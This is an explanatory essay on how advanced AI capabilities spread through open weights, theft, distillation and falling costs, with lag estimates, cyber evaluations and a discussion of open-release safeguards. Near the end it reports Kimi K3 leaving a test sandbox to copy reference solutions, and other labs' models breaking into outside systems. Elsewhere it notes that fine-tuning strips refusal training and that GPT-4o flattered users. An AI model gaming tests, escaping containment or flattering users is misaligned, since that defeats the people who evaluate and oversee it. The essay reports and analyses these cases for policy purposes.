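# AI proliferation: how open release, model theft and competition could spread advanced AI faster than institutions can respond

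## What the threat is and where the idea comes from

AI proliferation is the spread of advanced AI capabilities from the few organisations that first develop them to more companies, governments, groups and individuals. Much of that spread is welcome because it makes useful tools cheaper and reduces dependence on a handful of suppliers. But the same systems can help with cyberattacks, fraud and perhaps making biological weapons, and each new holder is another party that someone would have to trust, watch or stop. The strongest form of the fear is of a lawless and highly volatile world in which dangerous capabilities are common, shocks come often and without warning, and safety rules exist but nobody can enforce them.

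### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful text or computer code. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, even if the original developer objects.

The developer of a closed model keeps that file to itself. Users send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can record the requests, block some of them and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the file. British government papers often call such models "open-source", which is a little misleading, because a developer can publish weights while keeping its training data and code private.

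Most safeguards against harmful use are separate from the model file. Filters, monitoring and account bans belong to the service that the developer runs around the model, so a downloaded or stolen copy comes without them. Refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, is part of the weights, so a copy keeps it. The new holder can weaken it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning is also a common commercial practice. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 UK government paper, described it as the normal way to adapt a large model to new tasks. The paper added that even running an open model took more computing power than an average academic group had, so someone who holds a model may still be unable to use it fully.

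### From a new capability to weak enforcement

The argument starts with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, that can do something dangerous no earlier model could. At first only its developer has the capability, but then it spreads. The developer, or a rival that has caught up, may publish its model's weights. A spy or an insider may steal them. Another company may train its own model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, and gain similar abilities without access to the weights. Competition speeds all of this up, because a company that fears losing its lead has reason to release early and test less.

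Governments have more trouble controlling advanced AI as more people hold it. A government can inspect five developers whose names and addresses it knows, fine them and order them to withdraw a product. If ten thousand people run private copies, many of them abroad, the government has no logs to read or accounts to close. Deterrence also weakens, because the threat of punishment works only on people who expect the authorities to find them.

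Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, attributes the problem to a change in how much AI depends on computing power. Under the "Big Compute" paradigm, only a few firms can afford to build dangerous models, regulators can use the size of a training run as an early warning of what a model may be able to do, and inspectors can find and count the data centres. He expects five developments to weaken these advantages: small models, hidden models that their makers never report, models that users augment after release, training spread over many scattered computers, and open weights. His text is a master's dissertation that extrapolates from the trends of 2024, and he concedes that progress with small models may hit unknown limits. It is still useful because it covers ways other than publication in which the number of holders can rise.

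The chain can break at several points. A capability may stay too expensive for most holders to run, or prove less dangerous than it first looked. Defenders may also get ready in time. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, and the absorption time is how long defenders and institutions need to make the capability tolerable. If the absorption time is longer than the buffer, the capability becomes widely available before they are ready.

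The feared outcome is "lawless" and "high-volatility", and both terms need definitions that can be tested against evidence. "Lawless" here means that rules exist but no one can enforce them. The test is whether, after a serious misuse, an authority can identify the person responsible, reach that person, and prevent a repetition. A country may pass this test using ordinary criminal law, without any AI statute, or fail it despite having an elaborate one. "High-volatility" means that shocks are frequent, large and hard to forecast. Heavy but steady losses from fraud, which banks can price in advance, do not qualify, and neither does one disaster in a century. Either condition can also occur without the other. Rampant petty crime is lawless but not volatile, while financial markets can have repeated crises even when regulators have ample powers.

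### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known general version of the underlying worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), with little reference to AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. No ball can be put back, because a technology cannot be un-invented. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy.

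Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Physics, rather than anyone's choice, makes both very hard to produce, which is partly why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A government might ban research in nuclear physics, but students shut out of their field would guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. By the time governments confiscated glass and batteries, many cities would already have been destroyed.

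Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

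Three features make up the semi-anarchic default condition:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
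- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom names the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

All three hold today, and societies live with them because most people who would like to do enormous harm lack the means. An increase in the damage one person can do is enough to make this situation untenable, even if the police get no worse.

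Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. In Type 1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. His example is nuclear weapons that are easy to make. A technology that is harder to use must be more destructive to count as Type 1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

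In Bostrom's Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, so that only the side that struck first would survive. In Type 2b, many actors each gain from an action that does slight damage, and the damage adds up. His example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Neither case requires anyone to have unusual motives. Type 0 covers hidden risks, which even well-coordinated inventors may miss while acting in good faith. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. A similar mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere would have caused human extinction.

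AI proliferation has features of more than one of these types. The spread of capable models to individuals resembles Type 1. The pressure on developers to release early looks more like Type 2, because each firm gains from moving quickly and bears only part of the risk. Bostrom describes a similar pressure in the wartime atomic project. He suggests that its leaders might have gone ahead even if they had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

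The analogy with easy bombs also has limits. A model supplies knowledge and labour, but a would-be attacker may still need materials, equipment or luck. Most of the misuse that worries governments, such as fraud or the theft of trade secrets, falls far short of Bostrom's threshold, so a world could become lawless and volatile without being vulnerable in his sense. The hypothesis sets no date for the capabilities beyond "at some point", so a decade without disaster would not refute it. It is useful for asking which conditions would have to hold at the same time for wider access to become disastrous. On Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends once protective technology becomes reasonably affordable. The remedies he examines for the time before that, much stronger policing and global governance, are themselves controversial.

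### Scenarios of a world with many holders

Later writers turned the general idea into specific scenarios. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on science, drew up five scenarios for 2030, including one called the AI "Wild West". A summary formed an annex to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for that year's AI Safety Summit, and a longer version followed in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The scenarios were not government policy.

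The scenario is less extreme than its label suggests. The UK government's summary describes a "diverse range of moderately capable AI systems" in the hands of many different actors. Criminal groups use them for scams, hostile states clone voices and faces for espionage and political interference, and the authorities are "struggling with the volume and diversity of misuse". Large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all compete, and authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. No single published model triggers the harm. A release does trigger it in another scenario from the same set, "Unpredictable advanced AI", in which open-source developers release startlingly autonomous systems in the late 2020s. Attacks on infrastructure then become more frequent and severe, and by 2030 intelligence services learn of terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with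 the new tools.

New government interventions were deliberately left out of all five scenarios so that officials could use them to test policies. This is partly why the authorities are helpless in the "Wild West" scenario. It shows what might happen if governments did little, and is not evidence that they would fail if they tried.

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced the "Wild West" scenario with one named "Open Frontier". In this scenario, the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed greatly, Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Open models get more outside scrutiny, but they are harder to monitor and users can easily fine-tune their safeguards away. Western regulations have little influence over the leading Chinese systems, which is about as close as the British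 scenarios come to lawlessness as defined above. The Office also discusses the benefits at greater length than it did in 2023, including cheap adoption by businesses and less dependence on American suppliers.

"Open Frontier" and a companion scenario, "Slow Burn", both get the lowest score for AI capability, 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. "Open Frontier" scores 5 for how widely access is distributed and 2 for security, while "Slow Burn" scores 3 and 4. The Office built its scenarios by combining outcomes that experts judged coherent, and its notes already assume that accessible open-weight systems are easier to abuse, so the scores are not evidence that wider access reduces security. The Office does not estimate how likely either scenario is.

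In *The Narrow Path*, an edited version of a TED talk, the technology critic Tristan Harris (2025) summarizes the debate in two slogans. "Let It Rip" means open-sourcing and deregulating AI and speeding its benefits throughout society. Harris argues that this spreads power without responsibility and results in chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud and hacking, and dangerous work in biology. "Lock It Down" means regulating AI heavily and leaving it to a few trusted providers, which risks an unprecedented concentration of wealth and power, or dystopia. Harris wants a "narrow path" on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level.

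In the edited text, Harris calls chaos "the probable outcome" of decentralising AI, but on stage he called it "one of the probable outcomes", according to the transcript from The Singju Post. The more cautious wording is easier to defend because he lists harms without estimating how common they would become. "Let It Rip" also combines two separate choices, since a government could permit open weights and still regulate what people do with them.

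### How the number of holders changes the risk

A short calculation shows why the number of holders worries even people who think each one is fairly safe. Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that one holder causes no disaster is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *N* holders does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The values of *p* below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one.

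| Number of holders | Yearly risk if *p* = 0.1% | Yearly risk if *p* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

With five holders, a disaster is very unlikely in any single year. With a thousand, it is more likely than not, even though no individual holder has become more dangerous. The second column of risks shows that making each holder twice as safe roughly halves the total risk when there are few holders, but barely changes it when there are ten thousand. Bostrom makes a similar argument from the law of large numbers. If any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough group will contain people who do. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from such destruction, which in a world of eight billion is more than 8,000 people.

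The weakest assumption is that holders act independently. They live through the same wars and economic crises and hear about each other's acts, and Bostrom expects that one attack would give others the idea. In the extreme case, all thousand holders respond to a single trigger that occurs in one year out of a thousand. Each holder still has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that a year has any disaster falls from 63% to 0.1%, but a year with the trigger has a thousand of them. The long-run average is one disaster a year in both cases, but shared motives make shocks rarer and much larger, so the yearly number of disasters is much more volatile.

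Holders also differ in competence and intent, and later ones may not resemble the first. If the original five each carry a risk of 0.1% and the next 995 are so much less able that they carry 0.001% each, the total risk is only about 1.5%. If the newcomers are more reckless and carry 0.2% each, it is about 86%. We can't tell from a count of downloads which case is closer to the truth. Capable models can also make up for skills their users lack, which makes the risk harder to estimate.

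Deterrence lowers *p*. Most people who could profit from a crime hold back if they expect punishment, so good policing keeps *p* low among them. Bostrom objects that the apocalyptic residual would not be deterred even if capture were certain. The objection is strong for technologies that let one person kill millions, but much weaker for fraud or extortion, where offenders want to enjoy the proceeds. The formula also treats *p* as fixed while *N* grows. If each additional holder makes attacks harder for investigators to trace, *p* will rise too, and the table understates the danger.

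Defenders gain from the same tools and can keep some attempts from becoming disasters. If better defences stopped nine attempts out of ten, the yearly risk from a thousand holders would drop from 63% to about 9.5%. The offence-defence balance, which is how much a given investment helps attackers compared with defenders, varies by field. "Slow Burn", by the Government Office for Science, depicts defenders using AI to find and repair software flaws and to write new programs with far fewer of them. Bostrom doubts that any comparable protection against nuclear weapons is possible.

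## How quickly a frontier capability becomes common

A frontier capability may spread within months or over years, and defenders have that long to prepare. The usual estimate of this adaptation buffer is the capability lag, which is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The lag is only a proxy, because theft could end the buffer before any open-weight model caught up, and high running costs could keep a published model out of most people's reach.

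### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Open-weight models' lag on this index is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged about three months, or 7 points. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has put it at four months, or 8 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

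For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central estimates for both Gemini 3 Pro and the much newer GPT-5.5. A lag estimated from one pair of models is therefore very rough, and the averages are more reliable.

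*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the same look-back to another index and gives the most recent figures. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December. Release-day figures therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are on average.

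Governments worry more about hacking than about general scores. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One set of 70 tasks tested single skills, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

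AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. The one it describes in detail has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The two results for GLM-5.2 give AISI's headline estimate of a 4–7 month lag, down from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the cyber range than that estimate suggests, since it fell short of a closed model that was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier.

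AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also warns that its results don't generalise to other capabilities, so a four-month lag in hacking is not evidence of a similar lag in biology. The hacking lag also doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of its index. The two institutes use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from the narrowing that AISI found.

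Officials and commentators have mostly given longer estimates, of six months to a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in a 2026 evaluation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in June 2026 that America led China by six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. His estimate is not directly comparable, because it is for countries as a whole, and Chinese companies may have better models that they have not published. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives a lag of "less than one year" for open-weight models, which is an upper limit and so is compatible with Epoch's three months.

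### Did a Chinese model match Mythos?

In June 2026, some reports suggested that the lag had nearly disappeared in cybersecurity. *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, a news brief from OODA Loop, relayed a claim that Chinese systems had matched Mythos in some scenarios. Security researchers had found that a new model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) was as good as the latest American models at finding bugs, though weaker at other tasks. The model was evidently GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that month.

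CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does not support the broad version of this claim. CAISI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build an attack when given a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals and Mythos Preview achieved 57%. On 285 difficult hacking puzzles, they scored 39% and 66%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and AISI reached the same result on its narrow tasks.

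The narrower claim of parity in finding bugs may still be right. ExploitBench gives models the flaw, so it does not test the bug-finding that the researchers had praised. But parity there would matter less than it seems, since Axios reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer a month later. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench and completed AISI's whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Three months after Mythos Preview appeared, the best open-weight model the two institutes had tested had not matched its most dangerous skill.

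### Why the figures differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful case because three organisations, including its own developer, have results for it.

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's cyber range | Below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
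| CAISI's nine benchmarks in five fields | Similar to GPT-5 | about 8 months |

CAISI uses a method from exam statistics, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability increases. CAISI fits these values to all the results together, giving each field equal weight, and then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability as the model being evaluated. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

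Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, so the test could show almost no gap. On PortBench, where the model must rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Estimates for older models also depend on the tasks. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual programming problems, found that it matched the original GPT-4 with a lag of more than a year.

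Public benchmarks can also make the lag look shorter than it is, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached first. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see. The most likely explanation is that makers of open-weight models let test questions into their training data or tune their models to familiar tests. Part of the difference may also come from how the models are run. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions private, and a faulty set-up there would make the models look worse than they are.

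Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed per task. GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. When the model retried the tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, although part of that gain may come from the extra attempt. A larger budget changes the lag only if it helps one model more than another. AISI repeated its narrow tests with 50 million tokens per task and matched each open-weight model with the same closed models as before, so its estimate of the lag does not seem to depend much on the budget.

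A harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, can raise or lower a score in the same way. CAISI gets lower results than other testers on a well-known programming benchmark, and attributes this to differences in instructions, harness and token budget. Developers who report their own scores choose settings that suit their model. Distillation from closed models probably also shortens some lags, perhaps more for some skills than for others.

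Defenders need to know when anyone will be able to download the equal of a new closed model. All these estimates cover only abilities that open-weight models have already matched, and the abilities they leave out may be the slowest to spread. For cyber defence I would still plan on about four months, the short end of AISI's range, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

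### Falling costs

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published or stole any weights, because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of this falling cost. More actors can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every actor, including the leaders, gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

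If training efficiency triples in a year, a dangerous ability that first required a $300 million training run will require a $100 million run a year later, and any organisation with that much to spend can have it. Meanwhile, a company that still spends $1 billion gets what would have cost $3 billion the year before, and may discover abilities that nobody has had. The newcomers therefore remain behind the leaders, which gives some advantage to defenders who can use the leaders' models. But the older ability can still do harm, because the existence of a better model doesn't by itself stop an attack from working.

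If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of *r*² over two years. If efficiency triples each year, the cost falls ninefold, so matching the result of a $900 million training run would cost $100 million. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the cost falls 36-fold, to $25 million.

Nobody knows the true rate well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year, so a rate of 6x lies just outside it. Over two years the rate is squared, which makes the uncertainty much larger, and the $900 million run could then cost as little as $32 million or as much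 as $275 million. Cheaper chips would lower these figures further, but a small developer may not learn the methods that make a leading company more efficient.

Training from scratch is still a slow way for a capability to spread. If training costs fall 3x a year, an organisation with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait a little over four years before it could afford to repeat today's best training run. At 6x a year, it would wait about two and a half years. Open-weight models have typically caught up in months. Falling training costs therefore matter most where publication, theft and copying are blocked, because they limit how long those restrictions can keep a capability from spreading.

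Using a model has become cheaper at a similar pace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about 3x a year. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, but others can check its estimate against list prices. In August 2026, however, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output, the first rise in list price for an open-weight model. Even so, the sums are small. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

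### Running a model after downloading it

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A common program for running models needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips to run it. Mozilla's configuration for serving it to users lists 64 chips or more.

GLM-5.2 is smaller but still far too large for a home computer. It has 744 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). This design saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need a different 40 billion. At one byte per weight, the format in which CAISI ran the model, the weights alone fill 744 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory.

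People with less computing hardware can run only weaker models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model of any size trailed the top model by three points. The gap was 10 points for the best one that fits on a single server and 23 points for the best one that fits on a single data-centre chip. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Someone who uses their own desktop computer may therefore wait several months longer than the usual lag for the same capability.

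Most users don't need their own hardware to run a model. They can rent chips by the hour or pay a hosting company that already runs the model, and AISI's cost estimates assume prices of this kind. Both options involve a company that could in principle keep records or refuse a customer, so the need for hardware delays private, unobserved use much more than it delays use in general.

### From the buffer to exposure

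Exposure is the absorption time (how long society needs to adjust) minus the adaptation buffer, or zero if the buffer is longer:

Exposure = max(0, absorption time − adaptation buffer)

The result is a length of time, not an amount of damage. A year's exposure to slightly better spam may do less harm than a week's exposure to attacks on hospitals.

For cyber, the absorption time depends partly on how quickly organisations install security updates. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after an update became available to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% were still open after a year. If the buffer were four months, or about 120 days, and software makers issued all the necessary updates on its first day, which is a generous assumption, half of the flaws would be fixed well before it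 ended. The danger comes from the flaws that take longest to fix, which an average would hide. The slowest 8% would stay open for more than 245 days after the buffer ended, or more than 150 days if the buffer were seven months.

Finding the flaws and writing the updates takes time too. If that took three months, organisations would need about 145 days to fix half of the flaws, so a typical flaw would stay open for 25 days after the buffer ended. The work may also be growing, since each disclosed vulnerability means another update to write and install. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos and interpreted it as a sign that AI is finding them at scale.

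When a flaw is discovered after the capability has spread, there is almost no buffer. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker with an open-weight model can study a fix, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack before it reaches users, who are then exposed for the whole absorption time. Verizon's 55-day figure doesn't apply to Firefox, because browsers usually update themselves, but hospitals and factories have plenty of software that doesn't.

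Lawmaking is much slower than patching. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months later. If legislators had begun such a law on the day a new capability appeared, and the capability had become common four months later, it would have been common for about 35 months before the law was in force. If it had taken a full year to become common, the gap would still have been about 27 months. The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply only in August 2025, which adds another year.

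Lawmakers rarely start from nothing, although this calculation assumes they do. Fraud and computer intrusion were crimes long before language models existed. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission's proposal, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the bill already under negotiation. A law in force before a capability arrives can have an absorption time close to zero, provided that its wording covers the new case and someone can enforce it. A legislature that needs three years can fit inside a four-month buffer only by acting before the capability exists or by letting a regulator change the detailed rules more quickly.

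## Open release: what changes when weights are published

Developers cannot control most of the ways a capability spreads, but they can decide whether to publish a model's weights, when to do so and what conditions to attach. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot get them back, whatever anyone later discovers about the model.

### What the developer gives up

If someone spends a week asking a closed model for help breaking into hospital networks, an automated monitor may detect this, and the developer can close the account or call the police. The developer can also ask for proof of identity before offering riskier functions. The developer of a published model can do none of this to people who run their own copy. Those who use the model through a hosting company face only that company's rules, and can look for another host if they dislike them.

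Filters become optional when weights are published, because anyone who runs the model can leave them off. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish filters to go with their open-weight models, and these are useful to a business that wants a well-behaved product.

Closed developers can also correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could publish a better version, or make the model harder to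 find by asking Hugging Face to take the file down, but existing copies would still work.

New holders can also remove a model's refusal training cheaply. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Some holders weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to ordinary work. Licences don't reliably prevent misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, although its licence prohibited military use.

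The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Download counts don't show how many copies are running, or for whom. This makes it harder to investigate a particular crime. It also makes the dispute over openness harder to settle, because there is no complete record of the harm or the good that published models do.

### Kimi K3 before and after publication

Moonshot's Kimi K3 went through both stages within a fortnight. The company released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days it could still have decided to withhold them. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, which described the weights as still to come, found that the model's safeguards did not block offensive hacking and that it helped "without pushback", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* put it. Moonshot published the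 weights despite these findings.

The institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone had directed it and given it a way into the network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that their simulated network contained a deliberate route for the attacker and had no defenders, and that the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. A company with a competent security team would be a harder target.

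A more dramatic claim followed in August, when researchers announced that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment belonging to the UK institute. The finding came from Frontier Security, an American company that ran the test on its own with software AISI gives away (Insurance Journal, 2026). The software provides a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Frontier Security's sandbox blocked incoming traffic but let the model send requests out. Kimi K3 found this opening, went to the website where the test's reference solutions were stored and used them for its answers, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

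AISI replied that its tool had no inherent vulnerability, that the company's configuration had caused the problem, and that the company had offered no evidence for its claims. Both accounts agree on the main point, that someone left the model a way out. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called the behaviour "specification gaming", meaning that the model did what its task literally required, but in a way its testers had not intended. He also said that the lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The escape is poor evidence for that, because looking up an answer is not hacking, but the joint assessment is much better evidence.

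The tendency is not limited to open-weight models. In the preceding weeks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left their test environments and, unlike Kimi K3, had broken into other organisations' systems. Those models were either unreleased or running with safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered, so their developers could still change what the public would get. Moonshot can train a better-behaved successor, but it can't correct the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

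### Safeguards that might survive publication

A developer that can't control a model after release might try to build one with little dangerous knowledge to misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in biology by removing the relevant texts before training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the unfiltered collection for one model and the same collection after filtering for the others.

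The filter first used a simple program to flag documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. More than 90% of the collection passed this check. In the milder version of the filter, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version skipped this step and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

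The researchers tested the models with questions about harmless knowledge closely related to biological weapons. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with an expected 25% for guessing. On a version that asked the model to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

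The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, have typically failed within a few hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights). The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid the best of the older methods, had no effect on them. The filtered models were more resistant because fine-tuning had to teach them the material, rather than bring out knowledge they already had but were trained to withhold.

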